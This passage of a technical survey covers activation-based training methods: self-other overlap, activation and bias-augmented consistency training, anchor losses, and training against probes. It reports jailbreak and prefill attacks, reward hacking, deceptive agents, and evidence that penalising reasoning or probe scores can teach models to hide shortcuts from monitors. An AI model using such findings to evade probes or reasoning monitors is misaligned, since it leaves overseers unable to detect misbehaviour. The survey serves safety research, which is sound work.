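Carauleanu and colleagues also trained agents in a simple simulated world. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed the blue one. They first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. They then added a loss that pushed the blue agent's activations when the red agent was out of sight to match those when the red agent was in view, along with a term that kept the blue agent's movements close to its original ones. The blue agent then behaved much like one never rewarded for deception, even though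 the reward for deception was still in place.

This result has a simple explanation that doesn't involve empathy. An agent whose activations are the same whether or not the red agent is in view has lost the information it needs to lure the red agent. This also explains their finding that overlap alone could distinguish honest agents from deceptive ones, with 100 per cent accuracy given enough episodes, since an honest agent has little reason to represent the red agent.

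The word "you" in a story about burglars may also not refer to the model in the relevant sense. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that, to the extent a chat model has a self, it is the Assistant character that later training shapes, and that this character is distinct in the model's internal representations. A prompt that casts the model as a thief may activate a different character. Carauleanu and colleagues propose pairing the markers for the assistant and the user, which would address this problem more directly. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) similarly criticises the method for relying mainly on intuition and for working only if researchers have correctly identified the representations of self and other. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

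### Activation consistency training

The second use of a pairing loss is to make a model's behaviour more consistent. A model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, or refuse a dangerous request but comply when it is part of a role-play. In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each plain prompt with a "wrapped" version containing the suggestion or the jailbreak.

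They first tested whether matching activations would help by replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations on a wrapped prompt with those from the plain prompt. Replacing them at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 per cent, and replacing them at layer 20 alone raised it to 65 per cent. This was a better starting point than the one for self-other overlap, because it showed before any training that the target activations produce the desired behaviour.

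Activation consistency training (ACT) then trains the model to produce those activations itself:

$$\Omega_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,\,t} \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{plain}}) \big\rVert^2$$

The plain prompt's activations come from the frozen original model, so training changes only the wrapped prompt's activations. The loss averages over every layer, but only over the tokens in the longest ending the two prompts share. If the prompts are "What is 2 + 2?" and "I think it's 5. What is 2 + 2?", the loss covers the question but not the opinion. Tokens in the question can still carry the opinion's influence through attention. Matching at all positions made training unstable. The weight on the loss was only 0.0001, since even small activation gradients could change behaviour a lot.

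Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with an older method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which matches outputs. BCT records the model's own answer to the plain prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. The table shows, in per cent, how often models avoided sycophancy and how often jailbreaks succeeded on the ClearHarm benchmark.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: original | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeeding: original | ACT | BCT |
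|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

BCT and ACT worked about equally well against sycophancy, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. On harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, BCT reduced Gemini's rate of answering from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent, while ACT reduced it to 95.2 per cent. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had virtually no effect on harmless requests, which holds for the Gemma models. On a second set of 86 harmless prompts, though, Gemini answered 81.4 per cent after ACT, down from 89.5, a difference of seven prompts. Its accuracy on MMLU also fell by 2.5 points.

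They also compared both methods with preference training, which raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one, and with fine-tuning on answers from older models. Preference training protected Gemini against jailbreaks as well as BCT did, but it reduced helpfulness more. It also made Gemini more sycophantic. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent, which is a good reason to use the model's own answers or activations as targets.

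### Matching activations or matching outputs

ACT and BCT reach similar results by changing the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses during sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the paired activations, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore behave alike on two prompts while representing them less alike than before. Training Gemini with both losses gave about the same result against jailbreaks as BCT alone, perhaps because the small weight on ACT let the BCT gradients dominate.

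*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more models and attacks, and added versions that match feed-forward activations or attention patterns. On average across five open models, ACT worked best on one of two sycophancy tests, cutting the rate at which models followed a biased cue to 3 per cent of its original level. Matching attention patterns worked best on the other test.

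The ranking on jailbreaks did not replicate. Matching attention patterns and ACT did best across the five models. With BCT, the jailbreak success rate on Gemma 3 27B went from 49 to 51 per cent, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76 to 11 per cent on a benchmark with the same name. The different starting rates suggest that the jailbreaks differed, so BCT's advantage may depend on which ones a developer trains and tests on.

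An activation loss provides no training signal against some attacks. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's how". Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so words in the reply can't affect activations in the prompt. The shared part of the two inputs therefore has identical activations, and the loss and its gradient are zero from the start. BCT acts on the reply and, in Gautam and colleagues' tests, removed the attack's effect completely.

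Activation matching also failed when the problem built up over a conversation. After 20 rounds of rejection by a user, Gemma 3 27B wrote increasingly distressed replies. BCT nearly eliminated these, while all three activation methods made them more common. So activation matching suits cases where a misleading cue comes before text that both prompts share, while output matching suits cases where the fault develops in the reply. Activation matching seems able to work on reasoning models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested both methods on five reasoning models and found ACT competitive with other training-based defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

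A pairing loss such as ACT's can produce a compact change in a model, even though nobody chose the direction of that change. Researchers can locate the change afterwards, which helps them understand the trained model. Gautam and colleagues found that the activation methods all shifted Gemma 3 4B's activations in similar directions. On questions where the original model accepted a wrong suggestion and the trained one didn't, copying a single activation from a middle layer of the trained model into the original recovered 78 per cent of the improvement.

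Neither method can improve on the behaviour it copies. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied both methods to models they had trained to misbehave. ACT reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. But it reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and raised it by 19 points on average. BCT raised it by 10 points. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so training spread the sycophancy to wrapped prompts. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this problem in their jailbreak training by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form.

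### When the difference was useful

A common objection to self-other overlap is that an assistant needs to distinguish itself from the user. If a user wants a coffee, the assistant should get one for the user, not for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues try to limit the damage by training one layer on narrowly chosen prompts, and suggest adding a term that preserves ability, like the one for their simulated agents. This protects useful distinctions, but deception also depends on knowing that another party has different knowledge and goals. If a model keeps more of that knowledge, there is less reason to think it has lost the ability to deceive.

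Experiments with personas show the same kind of loss in a measurable form. When a prompt contains 32 harmless facts about a historical figure, a model may start to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to ignore such facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 real and fictional figures:

| Method | Adopts harmful persona | Adopts benign persona | Alignment score with benign persona |
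|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 97% | 90 |
| ACT | 39% | 49% | 96 |
| Matching feed-forward activations | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Matching feed-forward activations stopped the model from taking on Hitler's persona, but it also made the model's answers worse when the facts were about people such as Marie Curie. BCT did not make the answers worse, and Gautam and colleagues describe it as preserving the distinction between harmful and benign figures. But the pairs taught the model to disregard biographical context in general, so it no longer took on any persona from these facts. That would be a loss for a user who wanted a conversation with Curie.

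A model can also lose the ability to mention a misleading cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that when a cue had changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would therefore find it harder to see what had gone wrong. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT creates similar pressure, but they measured only BCT. The concern is plausible because ACT trains the model to process the question as though the cue weren't there, which may leave it unable to mention the cue.

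Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model chooses the suggested answer 40 per cent of the time with a cue and 5 per cent without it. Reinforcement learning then gives each response to the cued prompt a reward of

$$r = -(0.40 - 0.05)\,(T - 0.40)$$

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The rewards are −0.21 and +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On kinds of cue that weren't in the training data, this reduced bias at least as well as BCT and largely preserved mentions of the cue. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but used 128 sampled answers for each version of each question.

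A similar refinement of ACT would match only the part of the activation that changes the answer, so the model could still represent the cue elsewhere. But a developer would first have to find the relevant direction, which a pairing loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

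## Checking whether the concept is where the loss put it

An activation loss measures only the activations it is applied to, so it can be close to zero even when training has not achieved what the developer wanted. The network may keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere, or it may behave as it did before.

Within a single activation, SCA leaves little room for a copy. Rescaling fixes the length at 1, so if the anchor loss for a red example is Ω, the part of the activation at right angles to the anchor has a length of

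$$\sqrt{1 - (1 - \Omega)^2}$$

A loss of 0.02, for example, leaves a length of 0.2. But this limit holds only for the tokens and layers that the anchor term acts on. In a transformer, attention can carry information about red to other tokens, and the soft minimum is designed to leave most tokens alone. Losses on chosen features have the same weakness. In BLOCK-EM, the penalty stayed near zero while misalignment returned through other features.

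*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a clear case where training against probes left behaviour unchanged. The researchers trained probes to detect harmful answers from the activations of two models that readily comply with harmful requests. They then froze the probes and fine-tuned the models to lower the probes' scores. The loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying and still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. When the researchers instead updated the probes after every training step, so that the probes kept up with the model, harmful answers became much rarer.

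The checks below cover both problems. A failure at one is a reason to fix the loss before going on to the next.

| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment with the target | Examples of the concept point towards the target, with or without labels, and unrelated examples don't | Only labelled examples align, or everything does |
| 2. Fresh probes, with the target direction removed | The probe reads the concept much less well than in a comparison model | The probe reads it as well as before |
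| 3. Behaviour after removal | The model fails at tasks that need the concept and at little else | It still uses the concept, or unrelated abilities suffer |
| 4. Brief retraining | The model relearns the concept as slowly as one that never learned it | The concept returns within a few steps |
| 5. General ability | Scores and sample answers match those of a model trained without the added loss | Scores fall, or they hold while the answers get worse |
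| 6. Several random starts | Every run passes the other checks | Some runs fail |

### Alignment with the target

The developer runs new examples through the network and computes the cosine between each activation and the anchor. In 60 of the colour autoencoders, the anchor loss for red averaged 0.0029, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.997. The loss recorded during training can't replace this measurement, because the anchor term applied to fewer than one sample in a thousand.

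Examples of the concept that were never labelled should align with the anchor about as well as the labelled ones. The colour experiments almost guaranteed this, because the code redrew the labels each time a colour appeared. But a passage of text may appear only once in training. If most of the labelled passages about nerve agents came from one website, the network could lower the loss by aligning that site's style with the anchor. Testing unlabelled passages about nerve agents from other sites would reveal this mistake, because they would align less well.

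Unrelated examples should align with the anchor no better than a random direction would. In Fraser's first anchored transformer, the other colours moved along with red, and testing only red would not have revealed this.

### Fresh probes on what is left

To look for copies of the concept outside the target direction, the developer subtracts the component along that direction from every activation and trains a new probe to read the concept from the remainder. In a transformer, the developer trains a probe at each layer, and at several token positions if attention could have moved the concept.

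Because SCA rescales activations to a fixed length, subtracting the red component from a strongly red activation leaves a very short vector. A probe might then detect red from the shortness alone, even if the network kept no copy of it elsewhere. Rescaling the remainders to length 1 before training the probe removes this clue.

A high probe score is also hard to interpret. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports how well linear probes read 164 concepts from a model's residual stream at different stages of training. The median accuracy rose from 0.653 in the untrained model to 0.998 at the first checkpoint, and no concept scored below 0.902 at any trained checkpoint tested. With shuffled labels the probes scored 0.50, so they were detecting real information about the concepts. But a trained network represents so much that a probe can probably reconstruct most concepts from related ones.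 For example, it might identify red as a strong colour that is neither green nor blue.

The developer therefore needs a comparison, such as the same probe on an unanchored model with a random direction removed. If both probes score near 1, accuracy can't distinguish them, so the margin (how far apart the probe places the two classes) is more informative. In the *Calibrated concept profiles* experiments, the median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 during training and then fell to 14.8, while accuracy hardly changed.

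A fresh probe is also a search after training, so it can't prove that no copies remain. Testing what the model can do avoids this problem, because a copy that affects behaviour will show up even if nobody knows where it is.

### Behaviour after removal

The developer next suppresses or ablates the target direction and tests the model on tasks that need the concept and tasks that don't. The result can depend on which method they use. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* reports that in the autoencoder Fraser and Wielopolski trained with only attracting terms, the R² between damage and similarity to red was 0.99 after suppression but only 0.37 after ablation, which also damaged cyan. The alignment of red was the same in both tests.

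Removing a random direction and using a second measure of behaviour are both useful controls. Dang and colleagues scored Zephyr-7B's written answers to TruthfulQA by their overlap with reference answers, using BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words.

| Zephyr-7B | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Add the truth direction | 47.7 | 53.9 |
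| Ablate a random direction | 51.2 | 49.7 |
| Ablate the truth direction | 41.1 | 41.9 |

Ablating a random direction seems to make the model more truthful than adding the truth direction does, if truthfulness is measured by BLEU alone. The result of ablating the truth direction is more convincing because both scores fell.

### Brief retraining

A model may fail every question about a concept and still hold most of the knowledge in its weights. Retraining it briefly can show this:

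1. Remove the concept and measure the model's loss on texts about it.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of similar texts, measuring the loss every few steps.
3. Do the same with a model that never learned the concept.
4. Compare how many steps each needs to reach the loss of a model with nothing removed.

The clearest published example is Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, in which relearning took 350 steps after gradient masking but only 50 after RMU.

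The retraining texts shouldn't contain the facts being tested, because the model could learn those from scratch. For colours, a researcher could retrain on orange and pink and see whether pure red comes back.

The Zurich and Tübingen team ran a related test using "abliteration", which edits a model to remove the direction behind its refusals instead of retraining it. Abliteration raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B chat model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because those models almost never refused openly and so had little refusal to remove. Retraining on harmful answers would be a harder test.

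SCA has no published relearning test, and z0u's list of planned transformer checks doesn't include one. Testing the ablated model as it is would make red look harder to relearn than it really is. The gradient for the weights that write to a coordinate is proportional to the weights that read from it, and the gradient for the reading weights is proportional to the coordinate's value. Ablation sets the reading weights and the value to zero, so both gradients are zero. Ordinary training then can't revive the coordinate and has to rebuild red in the other coordinates. Someone with the weights could replace the zeros with small random numbers, so a fair test should do this too.

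Four dimensions are enough to represent every colour, so the five-dimensional autoencoder would probably relearn red in either case. The useful measure is how long it takes compared with a network that has never seen red.

### General ability and repeated runs

An anchored model has no earlier version to use as a baseline, so the developer has to train a second model without the added loss and compare the two on standard tests. They should also read some of the answers, because a benchmark average doesn't show changes like those in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments. There, the Llama model trained with updated probes scored 0.62 on MMLU, compared with 0.61 before, but the selected models explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, and many of their other answers were disrupted text. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it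 called a "bomb dish".

Repeating the training from several random starts shows whether the method works reliably, which matters for SCA because the selectivity of ablation varied so much between networks. If n runs all pass, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 45 per cent for 5 runs, 14 per cent for 20 and 5 per cent for 60. Few developers could afford to train a large language model even five times, but they can still apply the first five checks to the one model they intend to release, and use smaller models to estimate how often the method fails.

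### The objection that training teaches concealment

These checks would be less useful if the training had made the model harder to interpret. Researchers hope to use probes and similar tools to audit models for deception. If developers train on the same internal signals, a model might learn to represent bad behaviour in ways the tools can't detect, and then pass the audit. Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay.

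In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) describes the worry about training on internals as losing a test set, meaning evidence that developers keep out of training so they can check whether training worked. One comment on the essay explains why internals might deserve special protection. After training on a model's behaviour, researchers can still check its written reasoning, and after that its activations, but if they train on the activations, they have no deeper level left to check.

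Nanda replies that interpretability has more than one tool, so other kinds of probe may still work after linear ones have failed. Nanda also argues that training tends to find whichever solution is easiest to learn, so an intervention doesn't have to be unbreakable if an acceptable alternative is easier to learn than a way round it.

Anchoring allows an alternative like this, because the network may still represent the concept, but only in the chosen place. Fraser answers the objection by saying that SCA adds "no gradient signal against representing any concept", and expects anchoring to make the concept easier to learn, if anything. Whether this answer is right depends on the loss term.

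With an attracting term such as the anchor loss, moving the concept somewhere less visible makes the loss worse, because the loss is lowest when a labelled example lies exactly at the anchor. The term neither discourages nor rewards extra copies of the concept. In Fraser's transformer, probes could still read all the colours about as well as without anchoring. If a developer kept training the model while suppressing the anchored direction, though, training could start to reward a copy elsewhere.

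The reply is wrong, taken literally, about repelling terms. The anti-subspace term pushes every example off red's axis, including the 92 per cent of pure reds that have no label. Suppose the anchor and anti-subspace terms have equal weights and the code averages both over the whole batch. For pure red at an angle θ from the anchor, the average pull is 0.08 sin θ and the average push is 2 cos θ sin θ. They balance when

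$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.08}{2} = 0.04$$

which is 88 degrees from the anchor. Averaging the anchor term over labelled examples only, as Fraser's early code does, makes the pull much stronger. But there is still a gradient against representing unlabelled reds on the axis, and the network can satisfy it by representing them elsewhere. Although the term treats all colours alike, it acts most strongly on whatever has the largest component on that axis, which is usually red once the anchor has taken effect.

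Fraser's schedules reduce this pressure by weakening repulsion as training goes on. More complete labels would reduce it too. Strong early repulsion might still create copies of red that survive after the repulsion fades. The fresh-probe check would be the way to look for them.

### Probe scores as a training signal

Fraser's reply doesn't cover a penalty on a probe's score, because that loss directly rewards activations in which the probe doesn't find the concept. For a single linear probe with weights w and bias b, the Zurich and Tübingen team used

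$$\Omega_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + w \cdot h_t + b\big)$$

where T is the set of tokens in the model's own answers. A score above zero means that the probe detects the unwanted property. The loss for a token is 1.5 if its score is 0.5, and zero if its score is −1 or lower. A KL penalty on ordinary requests kept the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. There was no other training signal, so the model never saw an example of a good refusal.

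Training with updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The answers stayed coherent, unlike many in the harmfulness experiments.

The team then trained fresh linear probes on the finished models. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the unwanted property above a random one without it.

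| Training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Against a set of non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These results partly contradict what Nanda expected. Nanda guessed correctly that a fresh probe would still work after training against a frozen one. Nanda also thought that regularly updating the probes would be more dangerous, because it would push the model to become unreadable by any probe, but that didn't happen here. However, Nanda was concerned about the eventual effect of continued pressure, and these experiments trained only small sets of added weights and selected versions of each model that had kept 95 per cent of its general ability. The team leaves open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

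Other attempts have had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz (2025) reduced toxicity by adding a probe's score to the loss. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used probe scores as a penalty in the reward to reduce sycophancy, and Prasad and colleagues (2026) used them as a reward to reduce hallucinations. Training against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection instead of behaving better, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the regularisation.

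Researchers disagree about whether training against a probe is safer with a reward than with a loss. Nanda finds rewards less worrying because a loss gives the model a gradient through the probe, with exact information about how to lower the score, whereas a reward provides only the score afterwards. A commenter on Nanda's essay suspects that rewards are riskier, because a gradient will usually defeat only the probe it passes through, while learning from a reward may defeat other probes too.

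### A similar problem in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, outside any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

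If the 26 per cent rise is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused more shortcuts to go unmentioned.

The effect may be weaker in other models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

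Activations may also respond to training differently from text. A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it. But any information that later layers need to take the shortcut has to remain somewhere in the activations, where a newly trained probe might find it. The results with updated probes fit this account. However, a layer has thousands of dimensions that could hold the same information, and the gradient of an activation loss gives a direct signal for moving it.

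The outcome also depends on what the training rewards. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using labels or a monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because it had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. An anchor term is closer to this reward than to Google's penalty, because it lowers the loss for a labelled example when the concept becomes easier to find.
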